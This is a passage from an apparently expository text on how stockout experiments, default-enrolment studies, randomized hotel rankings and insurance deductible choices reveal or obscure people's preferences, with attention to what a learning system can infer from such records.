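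When Famous Amos cookies were removed, 20.7 per cent of their buyers switched to Sun Chips, a salty snack, according to the 2013 analysis. The random-coefficients logit put the figure at 0.7 per cent. Conlon and Mortimer note that Smartfood popcorn was in short supply at their largest site during the removal, for unrelated reasons, so some of the extra Sun Chips may have gone to people who wanted popcorn. The 2019 corrections lower the ratio from 40.4 to 15.7 per cent, but Sun Chips remain the leading substitute for the cookies. Making ratios add up to 100 per cent reduces noise, but it can't separate the effects of two products that were missing at once.

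Twix sales during the Snickers removal and Sun Chips sales during the cookie removal were both higher than in any control week, so the size of the jump doesn't show which result to trust. The popcorn shortage is a reason to doubt the Sun Chips result, and Conlon and Mortimer could find it only because they knew what else was in the machines. Such changes in the products stocked give a model useful data but distort the results of an experiment without simultaneous controls. A large disagreement between the model and the experiment is therefore a good reason to check what else changed.

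### Reactions to an empty slot

Even a perfectly matched removal would measure what people buy when they can see that something is missing. If seeing the gap affects them, they may not buy their usual second choice. *Consumer Response to Stockouts* (Fitzsimons, 2000) reports four laboratory experiments in which people's reactions depended largely on how the stockout affected the difficulty of choosing and how committed they were to the missing option. *Emotional Reactions to Stockouts* explains Fitzsimons's account in terms of reactance, the urge to resist a restriction on one's freedom. This is a problem for removal experiments because the most committed buyers are among those whose second choices the experiment is meant to reveal.

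The apology card may have softened the reaction. In a master's thesis that draws on Fitzsimons, Whitfield writes that people take a stockout less personally if they learn of it before choosing. Customers in Chicago could see the card before they paid, although someone who came downstairs for a Snickers had already chosen. Surprise may matter too, since *Brand loyalty in the face of stockouts* (2023) argues that unexpected stockouts cause more negative feeling than expected ones, and that this changes which substitute people pick. Debo and van Ryzin (2009) point out that an empty shelf can also make a product look popular and attract new buyers.

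The effects can outlast the stockout. In a large field test with a mail-order company, *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts* (Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester, 2006) found that a stockout also reduced demand for other items in the same order and for future orders. *Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays* estimates that making a customer wait for an out-of-stock item reduces that customer's orders by 2.1 per cent in the following year. A learner with only the order history could mistake the drop in orders for a loss of interest in products that were available all along.

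The removed products sold at a fairly stable rate after they returned, but Conlon and Mortimer could not test for lasting effects directly. They also did not vary the card. Leaving the slot visibly empty in some buildings and filling it with another snack in others would help to separate the effect of losing the option from the reaction to seeing it gone.

### Products that never come back

Shops often remove products for good, which gives customers no reason to wait. Mummalaneni and Zhang, in *Using Diversion Ratios as a Measure of Brand Performance*, used roughly 50,000 permanent removals of peanut butter products from shops between 2001 and 2011 to measure how much of a removed product's demand stayed with the same brand. Brands with a moderate amount of shelf space kept more of it than brands with very little or very much. Brands also kept more when the removed product had a very high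 or very low market share than when its share was moderate. They kept less in large shops and in shops with many competing brands, where customers had more alternatives.

Mummalaneni and Zhang interpret high retention as brand loyalty, but they acknowledge other explanations. Customers may stay with a brand because the removed jar was hardly different from the one beside it, or leave because a competitor ran a promotion. Shops and manufacturers also chose which products to remove, and may have dropped one because it sold badly, because supplies failed or because they had a dispute. Mummalaneni and Zhang therefore don't use their ratios to predict what would happen if a shop removed some other product. Fifty thousand removals give a more precise average than eight, but they don't remove the bias from how shops chose them. Mummalaneni and Zhang say that prediction would require removing the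 same product from some shops at random and leaving it in others, which they consider unrealistic for most firms.

### Who goes without

Removing a product on purpose breaks the usual link between its absence and the demand for it, and can show people's second choices even for a product that never runs out. But some customers can't buy what they want. In the four removals that Conlon and Mortimer reanalysed, roughly 2,700 to 3,500 customers a week used machines with a missing product, and between 134 and 274 of them would have bought it. Over a whole removal, 400 to 1,200 would-be buyers went without. The drivers had extra work and risked losing commission, so they were given $25 petrol gift cards each week as compensation.

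Removing Snickers hardly hurt Mark Vend. By the 2010 estimates, its profit rose by $2.65 a week, because it earned 21 cents on each Snickers bar and 48 cents or more on many of the substitutes. Conlon and Mortimer calculated the effects on Mark Vend and the manufacturers, but not how much worse off the customers were. A stocking system based only on total sales and profit would have no reason to bring Snickers back, even though it was one of the two best-selling chocolate products in the machines.

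Researchers can learn people's second choices without removing a snack for everyone. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) lists ranked choices, customer surveys and online tests that show different search results to different customers. An online test can hide an option from randomly chosen customers while others see the full range, which was impossible with the vending machines. Surveys don't require removing anything, but people can only report what they expect to buy, which may differ from what they buy at the machine.

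## Pension and drug plans chosen by default

Defaults are easier to study than missing products because changing a default doesn't take any options away. An employer that switches its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out still lets every employee join or stay out. If many more employees join after the switch, we would infer different preferences from the records before and after it, and neither inference is obviously right.

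Goldin and Reck developed a way to recover preferences from two such records, even when each person appears in only one. Their example is an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40 per cent of customers share their data when the company needs their permission (opt-in), and 65 per cent share it when the company uses the data unless they object (opt-out).

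### Choosing against the default

The method makes four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option people would prefer to end up with.
- Which default a person faces has nothing to do with how that person would choose. Assigning defaults at random guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- The default pulls everyone it affects towards itself, so no customer would share data under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

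The 40 per cent who share under opt-in choose against the default. By the fourth assumption, they would also share under opt-out, so they are *consistent choosers*, people who would choose the same option under every frame studied. By the third assumption, they prefer sharing. Likewise, the 35 per cent who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in, so they prefer to keep their data private. The two records cover different customers, but the second assumption lets us apply both percentages to all customers. So 40 per cent would share under either default, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and the other 25 per cent accept whichever default they get.

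That makes 75 per cent of customers consistent choosers, and 40/75, or 53 per cent, of them prefer sharing. In general,

share of consistent choosers who prefer an option = a / (a + 1 − b)

where a is the share of people who choose the option when they have to opt in, and b is the share who end up with it when they have to opt out. The denominator is the share of people who are consistent choosers.

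The formula gives no information about the preferences of the 25 per cent who follow the default. If none of them prefer sharing, 40 per cent of all customers do, and if all of them prefer it, 65 per cent do. The proportion of customers who prefer sharing therefore lies between the two observed percentages, and this range is wider when the default has a stronger effect.

Without the fourth assumption, some customers might do the opposite of whatever the default suggests. The method would count such a person as a committed sharer under opt-in and a committed refuser under opt-out, which pulls the estimate towards one half. The 53 per cent then becomes a minimum for the consistent choosers, and the possible range for the share of all customers who prefer sharing widens to 5 to 100 per cent.

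A simpler approach would be to assign defaults at random and average the results. This treats half of the default followers as wanting the option and half as not wanting it. In the example the average is 52.5 per cent, which is close to 53 only because the consistent choosers are almost evenly divided. Suppose 70 per cent share under opt-in and 95 per cent under opt-out. The average is 82.5 per cent, but 93 per cent of the consistent choosers prefer sharing, because 70 per cent of people would always share and 5 per cent would always refuse. The average would be right for the whole population only if the default followers were evenly split, and nothing in the records supports that. Goldin and Reck point out that randomizing the wording of a referendum has the same effect, and could change the result if the measure needs a supermajority. Random defaults are still useful to a learner, as long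 as it records which default each person faced.

### Joining a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the formula to a large American health care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied in 2001. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically and paid 3 per cent of their salary into the plan unless they chose otherwise. Under both policies, it added 50 cents for every dollar that employees contributed, up to 6 per cent of salary. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under opt-in and 85.9 per cent under opt-out.

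By the formula, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to join. The other 36.8 per cent followed the default. Among all employees, between 49.1 and 85.9 per cent preferred to join. Without the assumption that the default pulls everyone the same way, the records show only that at least 35 per cent preferred to join.

The firm didn't assign the policies at random, but the employees who started before and after the change had similar characteristics. Goldin and Reck found higher enrolment under opt-out in every group they examined, as the fourth assumption requires, although this can't rule out a few contrarians within a group. They doubt that employees took the default as advice from their employer, which could have changed what they preferred, because employees who had joined under the old policy didn't move their contributions to the new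 default rate.

The third assumption is harder to check, because people can make the same mistake under both defaults. An employee who gives too much weight to today's spending may stay out of the pension either way, and the formula would count this as a preference for staying out. John Conlon's experiment in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (2025) shows how such mistakes can arise. Participants knew what each feature of an option was worth to them, because the experiment set its value, yet they responded much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them pay more attention to it, even if they already knew the value. If people overlook the same feature under every default, comparing defaults won't reveal the mistake.

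### Who follows the default

At the insurance firm, lower-paid employees were more likely to follow the default. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher-paid group was also 41 points more likely than the lower-paid group to prefer joining the plan. Most consistent choosers who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred to stay out.

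Staying out may have been sensible for many of these employees. They could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen to join were also the most likely to leave before then. This pattern suggests that the formula measures real preferences among the consistent choosers.

It also suggests that default followers may want something different from what consistent choosers want, since groups with more consistent choosers had a stronger preference for the pension. One possible reason is that a trait such as education affects both how people respond to defaults and what they want. Another is that people make the effort to choose when they have a lot to gain. If people who want a pension usually want it badly, while those who don't want one hardly mind having it, those who want one will be more likely to act against an unwelcome default.

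Goldin and Reck therefore estimated employees' preferences under several assumptions about the default followers:

| Assumption about default followers | Default followers who prefer to join | All employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| No keener to join than consistent choosers | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
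| Passive because they have less at stake than others in their group | 56% | 69% |

Every row uses the same enrolment records, so the difference between 71 and 56 per cent comes entirely from the assumptions. Most of the estimates imply that a majority of employees wanted the pension. But 56 per cent is not much better than chance for a system that has to decide what a particular default follower wants.

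New data could replace some of these assumptions. Goldin and Reck propose using a "decision quality instrument", a change that affects how strongly people depend on the default but not what they want. Suppose the internet company introduces a simpler privacy form. Sharing rises from 40 to 45 per cent under opt-in and falls from 65 to 50 per cent under opt-out, so 95 per cent of customers are now consistent choosers. The new form adds 5 percentage points of consistent sharers and 15 of consistent refusers. Only a quarter of these newly consistent customers prefer sharing, compared with 53 per cent of the original consistent choosers.

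Goldin and Reck had no such data for the pension plan. They suggest offering a simpler sign-up process or financial counselling to randomly chosen employees. Counselling is riskier because it could change what employees want as well as help them act on it.

### Making everyone choose

An employer can also remove the default and require a decision. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2005) studied a large financial services company that did this until November 1997. New employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The personnel department reminded those who forgot, and only about 5 per cent never returned it. The company then moved to a telephone system, and employees stayed out of the plan unless they called to join. It made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect enrolment.

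Three months after starting, 69 per cent of the employees who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those who started a year later under the telephone system. The gap shrank from 28 percentage points to 17 after two years and 5 after 42 months. The telephone group took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the other group had at three months. Many of the employees not in the plan at three months had therefore only put off joining, and a learner trained on the early records would have wrongly treated their delay as a refusal.

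The deadline does not seem to have led to careless decisions. Employees who had to decide chose, on average, about the same contribution rates that similar employees under the telephone system reached after 30 months. Their rates also varied less among people with the same pay, age, sex and marital status.

The comparison is imperfect because the company also improved the plan when it introduced the telephone system, for example by letting employees borrow from their savings. Carroll and colleagues therefore think 28 points understates the effect. The figure could also be too high, because employees who declined on the form expected to wait until the following January for another chance, which may have pushed some to join early. But this can't explain why the gap lasted for more than a year.

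The 69 per cent figure is close to Goldin and Reck's lower estimate for the insurance firm. But the two firms had different employees and pension terms, so the similarity doesn't show that the lower estimate is right.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring people to choose works best when they tend to procrastinate and want different things. They favour defaults when people know little about the options, as with the investments inside a pension. Requiring people to choose removes the default's influence but doesn't teach them about the options.

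### Drug plans assigned at random

The benefits of a pension may be decades away, and people might pay more attention if a bad default hurt them within weeks. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) tests this with Medicare Part D, an American programme in which private companies sell subsidized prescription drug insurance to older people. The study covers people over 65 whose low incomes qualified them for full subsidies. They could choose from several plans with no premium, and they paid the same small charges for covered drugs in every plan. The plans differed mainly in which drugs they covered. People could switch in any month, and the government randomly assigned a free plan to anyone who didn't choose one.

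The study uses three natural experiments, in which similar people end up in different situations without a researcher arranging it. In the first, which looks at people who had just turned 65, only 16 per cent rejected the randomly chosen plan before it started, and 45 per cent made any choice of their own within five years.

The second arose because each year some plans raised their premiums above the subsidy and stopped being free. The government then moved the people it had placed in those plans to another randomly chosen free plan, unless they objected. Insurers couldn't predict exactly where the cut-off would fall, so people in plans just below and just above it were similar. Fewer than 1 per cent of those just below it changed plans, compared with about 97 per cent of those just above it, almost all of whom were moved by the government. A learner would have inferred strong loyalty to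 the old plan from the first group and a strong wish to leave it from the second.

People above the cut-off could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month, and this new premium explains at most a quarter of the difference. People who had originally chosen their plan stayed in it by default even after it stopped being free, and their rate of leaving rose by only about 20 percentage points at the cut-off.

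Spending on drugs, including the insurers' and the government's share, fell by an average of 6.4 per cent among people whose default plan changed. It fell by 12.6 per cent for those who happened to get a plan in the worst fifth of those available to them, judged by how many of their existing prescriptions it covered, and by 4.3 per cent for everyone else. Yet people with the worst plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan for themselves than people with the best.

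Brot-Goldberg and colleagues then looked at the tenth of people for whom the available plans differed most. In this group, a badly fitting plan cut drug spending by almost 30 per cent. Even so, the share who made their own choice rose only from 3.4 per cent with the best-fitting plans to 7.6 per cent with the worst. People accepted the worst-fitting plans almost as often as the best-fitting ones, so a learner who saw someone stay in a plan would have almost no evidence that it was a good one.

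If switching costs explain why people stay, some of those costs must be very large. People in the worst plans lost about $1,112 worth of drugs, and they could have returned to their old plan for at most $72 a year. If they valued the drugs at their price, the 92.4 per cent who did nothing must each have faced a switching cost of more than $1,040. Another 3.4 per cent faced almost no cost, leaving only 4.2 per cent in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this split implausible, especially since returning to a familiar plan required almost no searching.

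The third experiment tested whether each person has a fixed cost of this kind. If so, only about 4 per cent of people should choose their own plan on some occasions but not others. When 84 plans closed, everyone in them faced random reassignment, including people who had chosen their plan themselves. Of the 32,852 people affected, 26.5 per cent chose either the closed plan or its replacement, but not both. Only about a quarter of those who had chosen the closed plan also chose its replacement. From this, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a third of the variation in attention came from lasting differences between people and two thirds from temporary changes within individuals.

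They conclude that people stay passive mostly because their attention varies for reasons unrelated to how much they could lose. Many may also not know that they can switch. The weakest point in the argument is how it values the lost drugs. If all drugs of the same type were equally good, the average loss would be 2.1 per cent instead of 6.4. A burden that changes over time, such as fatigue, could produce the same pattern, but it would have to be common and severe.

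These findings affect how far a learner can generalize from consistent choosers. If attention has little to do with the stakes, consistent choosers are closer to a random sample, and their preferences are a better guide to everyone else's. That would count against the lowest estimate in the pension table, which assumes that default followers have less at stake. But consistency at the insurance firm rose steeply with pay, so attention was hardly random there. The closed plans also show that a learner can't label someone a consistent chooser after one decision and rely on that label for the next.

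### What staying put means

Someone who keeps a default may be avoiding real trouble or making a mistake. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe both possibilities with one model. People behave as if leaving the default had a cost, and they leave only if the gain is larger than this as-if cost. Some fraction of the cost, π, is a real loss to the person, and the rest affects only behaviour:

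well-being after leaving the default = value of the preferred option − π × as-if cost

Suppose an employee would gain $500 by changing a pension contribution but acts as if the change would cost $2,000. Let π be the share of that cost that is real. The employee keeps the default whatever π is. If the whole cost is real, keeping the default avoids a net loss of $1,500. If only 8 per cent is real, the change would cost $160, and the employee gives up a net gain of $340 by keeping the default. Choices can therefore reveal the as-if cost, but not π.

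The value of π depends on why people stay. It is 1 if they correctly judge that the paperwork isn't worth the trouble, and 0 if it never occurs to them that they could change. It is between 0 and 1 for procrastinators, because the effort is real but they give it too much weight when the benefits come later.

Using contribution records from another firm, Goldin and Reck estimate an average as-if cost of $2,028 for an employee earning $40,000. If less than about 8 per cent of this cost ($160) is real, the best policy is to make everyone choose. Otherwise the best policy is to set the default that the fewest employees would reject, which at this firm was the contribution rate that earned the largest payment from the employer. If the cost is entirely real, making everyone choose is the worst policy. In an earlier draft, Goldin and Reck (2017) thought that the real costs were probably low enough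 to favour making everyone choose. But they found that uncertainty about those costs favoured the default, because making everyone choose does much more harm if the real costs turn out to be high.

Laboratory evidence suggests that at least some of the cost is real. In an experiment by Altmann and co-authors, people were more passive when their mental resources were scarce. Encouraging them to choose improved the decision in question but worsened their decisions elsewhere. *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) found that good defaults and simpler choices improved the decision in question and also had benefits beyond it. Attention saved on one decision is therefore worth something to people, although these experiments don't show how much of a $2,000 as-if cost it explains.

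In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) doubt that switching costs alone can explain why employees stay with the default. In their basic model, 60 per cent of employees act as if leaving the default is costly, and the average cost for this group is more than $3,200 on a salary of $40,000. They find it hard to believe that a typical employee would turn down even $100 to avoid a pension decision. Procrastination doesn't easily explain the behaviour either. For employees who foresee their own delays, the model works only if they value future benefits at about a hundredth of present ones, far below the usual estimates.

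Bernheim and colleagues prefer anchoring as the explanation, meaning that the default acts as a suggestion and changes which contribution rate seems right. Once their model includes anchoring, the estimated average cost of leaving the default falls to $54. They can separate the two effects because each produces a different pattern of contribution rates. If leaving the default is costly, few people choose rates just above or below it, since the small improvement isn't worth the cost. Anchoring draws people towards the default without creating this gap.

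The model with anchoring fitted the records slightly better, but Goldin and Reck note that adding a parameter was bound to improve the fit. They also cite evidence from pensions, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats that people are less likely to choose an option when the default is close to it. Switching costs predict this pattern, whereas anchoring would make people more likely to choose options close to the default.

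Under anchoring, the contribution rates of people who reject the default would no longer show their preferences. An employee who rejects a 3 per cent default and chooses 5 per cent might have chosen 8 per cent if there had been no default. The formula for consistent choosers still works for the decision to join, because anchoring also pulls everyone towards the default.

Bernheim and colleagues find that almost any default contribution rate could be the best one, depending on why defaults affect employees' choices and which choices count as evidence of well-being. The best rate varies much less if anchoring is excluded as an explanation and forcing employees to choose is excluded as a policy. The rate that earns the full employer contribution then does well under most explanations.

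### Whether default followers have a preference

All these estimates assume that people who follow the default have a preference that a learner could find. Goldin and Reck acknowledge a different view, citing the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" On this view, the 25 per cent of customers who would share data under one default and refuse under the other have no preference that ought to count, so the 53 per cent is the final answer. Removing the default and asking these customers to choose would create a preference instead of revealing one, so the working definition of a genuine preference would not apply to them.

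Bernheim and colleagues take a position between these two. They treat one option as better for a person only if the person would choose it over the other in every relevant frame, and otherwise leave the comparison open. They disregard a choice only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This approach avoids inventing preferences, but it leaves many comparisons unresolved when a default changes many people's choices.

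Some evidence suggests that people have preferences that defaults don't create. *Defaulting Investors Toward Sustainability* (Hornuf, Merkle and Zeisberger, 2026), a field experiment on sustainable investment, found that financial returns remained the main influence on investors' decisions. At the company Carroll and colleagues studied, employees who had to decide within 30 days chose about the same contribution rates that others reached after 30 months. This would be unlikely if the deadline had created their preferences. But the match is between averages, so some individuals may still have picked a rate arbitrarily.

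The drug plans suggest that it also matters what the preference is about. People who have never compared two insurance plans may have no preference between them but still want the medicines they have been taking. A learner could then find out more from their prescriptions than from the plans they stayed in. Maine does something similar when it assigns people to drug plans, using their past prescriptions to find a plan that covers those medicines instead of choosing one at random.

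## Hotels and insurance options that buyers never considered

Many people who kept an assigned drug plan may never have looked at another one. People who make an active choice can miss options too. When someone books a hotel from a list of thirty, the booking doesn't show whether they rejected the hotel in twentieth place or never saw it.

Records from an ordinary list can't settle this, because websites put the hotels they expect people to want at the top. The travel site Expedia, for example, used past clicks and bookings to predict which hotels users would choose, and listed those first. The top hotel therefore gets more clicks both because more people see it and because it is better. Following one hotel as it moves up and down the list doesn't solve the problem either. Eisfeld (2023) found that Expedia tends to show a hotel lower down when its price is higher, so a drop in clicks could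 come from the position or the price.

### Expedia's random lists

Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some users hotels in random order, while the rest saw the usual order. Ursu (2018) used these records in *The Power of Rankings* to measure the *position effect*, the change in clicks or purchases caused only by where an item appears. The data in Ursu's 2016 dissertation, an earlier version of the study, cover 166,036 searches, 31 per cent of them with a random list. The average list had 27 hotels.

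The list showed each hotel's price, star rating, review score and a few other features. Users had to open a hotel's page to see more or to book. In the random lists, good and bad hotels were equally likely to appear in any position, so differences between positions show the effect of position alone. The table compares hotels near the top with those in position 21 or lower, after allowing for the features shown in the list.

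| Position in the random list | Difference in the share of users who opened the hotel | Difference in the share who booked it after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | +2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |
| 16–20 | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

Position strongly affected which hotels people opened, but none of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Hotels near the top still got more bookings, because more people opened their pages.

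Under Expedia's usual order, position seemed to matter at both stages. The online appendix to Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* reports that users who opened a hotel's page were 8 percentage points more likely to book if the hotel was first on the list than if it was last, even after accounting for price, stars and the other listed features. The random lists suggest that this difference came from qualities that affected Expedia's ranking but weren't captured by the listed features. A learner trained only on the usual lists would have wrongly attributed the difference to position.

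The sizes of the effects in the two groups aren't comparable because of how Expedia chose the searches it released. It left out every search without a click and included extra searches that ended in a booking, especially from the usual lists. As a result, about 8 per cent of the random-order searches in the data end in a booking, compared with about 92 per cent of the others. The missing searches may be numerous, since 77 per cent of searches in records that Ursu obtained from another travel site had no clicks. The experiment therefore shows how position affected people who opened at least one hotel, who may be more patient than those who opened none.

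### Correcting clicks for attention

The simplest way to use such results is the examination model, in which a user clicks on an item only after seeing it and finding it appealing:

probability of a click = probability of seeing the item × probability that it appeals to someone who sees it

Suppose 80 per cent of users see the top listing and 8 per cent click on it, while 20 per cent see the tenth listing and 4 per cent click on it.

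| | Top listing | Tenth listing |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see it | 80% | 20% |
| Users who click on it | 8% | 4% |
| Share of those who see it who click | 10% | 20% |

The top listing gets twice as many clicks as the tenth, but the tenth gets twice as many clicks per person who sees it. To estimate how appealing each listing is, we can divide its clicks by its chance of being seen. This is a form of propensity weighting, which researchers also use to correct song ratings.

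Websites often don't know how many people saw each listing, but they can compare how many see each position by showing hotels in random order. Suppose that 12 per cent of users then click on the first listing and 3 per cent on the tenth. The hotels in the two positions are equally appealing on average, so four times as many users must see the first. This ratio fits the 80 and 20 per cent in the table, but it also fits 40 and 10 per cent, which would mean that the listings in the table appeal to 20 and 40 per cent of those who see them. Either way, the tenth is twice as appealing as the first. Clicks from random lists can therefore show how appealing hotels are relative to one another, but not how many people would like each one.

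The model also predicts that appealing items gain more from a good position. Suppose moving a hotel from tenth to first raises the share of users who see it from 20 to 80 per cent. Its click rate rises by 12 percentage points if it appeals to 20 per cent of users, but by only 6 points if it appeals to 10 per cent. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) reports this pattern in Expedia's randomly ordered lists. According to the March 2026 revision, moving up one place raised the click rate by 0.19 percentage points for cheap hotels and by less than 0.07 points for expensive ones with otherwise average features. A learner that subtracted the same number of clicks from every hotel in first place would therefore correct too little for popular hotels and too much for unpopular ones.

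The examination model assumes that the chance of seeing a listing depends only on its position. That assumption fails if people stop scrolling once they find something they like, because fewer people will reach the tenth listing when the list starts with good hotels. Allowing for this requires a model of when people stop looking.

### When to stop looking

Ursu used a sequential search model, in which a user decides after each hotel whether to open another. The user sees the whole list for free, including prices and star ratings, but has to open a hotel's page to learn the rest. Opening a page has a cost in time and effort, which depends on the hotel's position:

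cost of opening a hotel = e^(k + δ × position)

Here k sets the general level of the cost and δ determines how quickly it rises down the list. The user follows a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman derived in 1979. Each unopened hotel has a *reservation value*, which is the value of the best option so far at which opening the hotel would be only just worth the cost. The user opens hotels in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best option so far is worth at least as much as the highest remaining reservation value. The user then books that option, or books nothing if that is better.

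Suppose a hotel looks worth $20 more than its price, and its page will show whether the true difference is $50 or −$10, which are equally likely. If opening the page costs $5 near the top of the list, the hotel's reservation value there is $40, because a user who already has an option worth $40 has a 50 per cent chance of gaining $10, which is worth $5 on average. Lower on the list, where opening the page costs $10, the reservation value falls to $30. A user with an option worth $35 would therefore open the hotel's page if it were listed near the top but not if it were lower down.

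Ursu estimated the preferences and costs that best explained the clicks and bookings on random lists in Expedia's four largest destinations. In the 2018 article, moving a hotel down one place raised the cost of opening it by the equivalent of $1.92 on average. The dissertation's estimate was $2.64, ranging from $0.84 to $5.09 across the four destinations, so the figure depends on the destination and the details of the model. Earlier studies of ordinary hotel rankings produced estimates as high as $35, although one that could follow the same person across several searches found only about 25 cents.

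The model estimates the total cost of opening a page less reliably. The dissertation's estimates exceeded $127, which is implausibly high for a click. Ursu attributes this mainly to the data, in which most searches have exactly one click and nothing links one person's searches. If someone opens five hotels in five separate searches, the model treats this as five people who each stopped after one. In the records from the other travel site, combining each person's searches reduced the estimated cost from $71 to $30.

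People may open fewer hotels lower down because they find scrolling tiresome or because they expect the better hotels to be at the top. To separate these explanations, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia placed in fifth position on most lists. An advertisement there pushed the fifth hotel into sixth position without changing its rank among the hotels. Users opened the displaced hotel about 2 percentage points less often, which suggests that effort matters. But the comparison depends on the 1.2 per cent of users who didn't see these advertisements, and their trips began about 16 days sooner after the search. Ursu argues that whether the advertisements appeared depended on which rooms were available, not on who was searching.

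### Hotels that users never reached

Greminger pointed out a problem with treating a low position as a higher cost of opening a page. In the example above, the hotel with the $10 opening cost would have to look $10 better to be as worthwhile to open as the one with the $5 cost. If so, the hotels people open far down the list should be unusually promising, and people should book them more often. But users in Expedia's experiment were equally likely to book an opened hotel wherever it was on the list.

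In Greminger's model, users start with only the first hotel in view and can then scroll to the next, open a hotel they have already reached, or stop. A hotel in twentieth place gets few clicks because few users reach it, and those who do treat it like any other. Greminger fitted this model and one of Ursu's type to the same random lists. The Ursu-type model better predicted how clicks fell with position, but greatly underestimated the fall in bookings. Greminger's model fitted the fall in bookings closely and the fall in clicks reasonably well.

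Greminger estimates that revealing one more hotel costs a user about 2 cents. This is the cost of seeing the next hotel, while the $1.92 is how much more it costs to open a hotel one place lower, so the smaller figure doesn't correct the larger one. Even 2 cents can stop someone from scrolling, because the next hotel is unlikely to be one they would book. Expedia didn't record how far anyone scrolled, so both models infer attention from clicks and bookings. Greminger also has to assume that users know roughly how good the hotels are on average. Without it, someone who dislikes scrolling would look the same as someone who expects nothing good further down.

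The choice of model affects what a website should do with the preferences it learns. According to Greminger, Ursu's estimates imply that ranking hotels by how much users would like them would reduce Expedia's revenue in three of the four destinations. In Greminger's simulation, a ranking designed to benefit users raised revenue by 5.9 per cent compared with a random list, while Expedia's usual order raised it by only 1.4 per cent. Both models were fitted to the same experiment, so randomizing the lists did not remove the need for assumptions about how people search.

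### Choosing a car-insurance deductible

Often there is no randomized experiment, and no list whose order might suggest what people saw. Barseghyan and colleagues studied such a case, the choice of a deductible for car collision insurance. The deductible is the part of the repair bill that the owner pays before the insurer pays the rest. A large American insurer offered deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and charged higher premiums for the lower ones. The data cover 111,890 households that first bought this insurance between 1998 and 2007. The study used only each household's first purchase, since a household that renews may simply be keeping its old deductible.

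Economists use choices of insurance deductible to measure risk aversion, or how much people will pay to avoid an uncertain loss. On average, a $250 deductible cost $65 a year more than a $500 one. The average household had an 8.8 per cent chance of making a claim, so the lower deductible would save it about $22 a year in repair bills. A household that paid the extra $65 looks very cautious, but it may never have considered the $500 deductible. The sales agent may not have mentioned it, or the household may have ruled it out because it couldn't find $500 at short notice.

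Researchers usually assume that every household considered all five deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues instead assume only that each household considered some minimum number of them, here three, and leave open which ones and why. This allows for the possibility, for example, that cautious households are more likely than others to overlook the high deductibles.

### Bounds from a minimum number of options

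A smaller example shows how a minimum rules out some preferences. Suppose an insurer offers a low, a medium and a high deductible, and 30 per cent of households choose low, 50 per cent medium and 20 per cent high. Cautious households like low best and high least, while bold households have the opposite order. Those in between like medium best, so no household ranks medium last.

Now suppose every household considered at least two of the three options. Then nobody chose their least favourite, because they had also considered something better. The 30 per cent who chose low must prefer it to high, since otherwise low would be their least favourite. For the same reason, the 20 per cent who chose high must prefer it to low. So between 30 and 80 per cent of all households prefer low to high.

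| Share of households that prefer | If everyone considered all three | If everyone considered at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 30% | 0–80% |
| Low to high | 30–80% | 30–80% |
| Medium to high | 80% | 30–100% |

The comparison between low and high is no less certain than before. The other two comparisons are much less certain, because a household that chose low may have liked medium better but not considered it, and one that chose medium may have overlooked low.

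Premiums and claim rates show how cautious a household must be to prefer one deductible to another, so each range limits how many households can be that cautious. Because premiums and claim rates varied across households, the real data provide many such limits. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that risk aversion has the same distribution at every premium and claim rate, and look for distributions that satisfy all the limits. If every household considered at least three of the five deductibles, each must have chosen one of its three favourites.

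Someone with a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 loses $100 on average, and their risk premium is how much more than $100 they would pay to avoid the risk. For a household with average risk aversion, the estimated premium is between $62 and $307. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households caring only about the average cost. An earlier study of Israeli car insurance, which assumed that buyers considered every deductible, implied a risk premium of $267. The new range includes that figure, but it shows that much less cautious people can also make these deductible choices.

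Stronger assumptions greatly narrow the range. If every consideration set of a given size is equally likely, the risk premium is between $115 and $117. If each deductible has its own fixed chance of being noticed, it is between $211 and $216. Both versions assume that what households notice is unrelated to how cautious they are. The second estimate is nearly twice the first, so the apparent precision comes from the assumptions. The data contradict the first version, which implies a risk premium of at least $86 for the household a quarter of the way up from the least cautious, while the weaker assumption allows at most $78.

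### Why so many people chose $200

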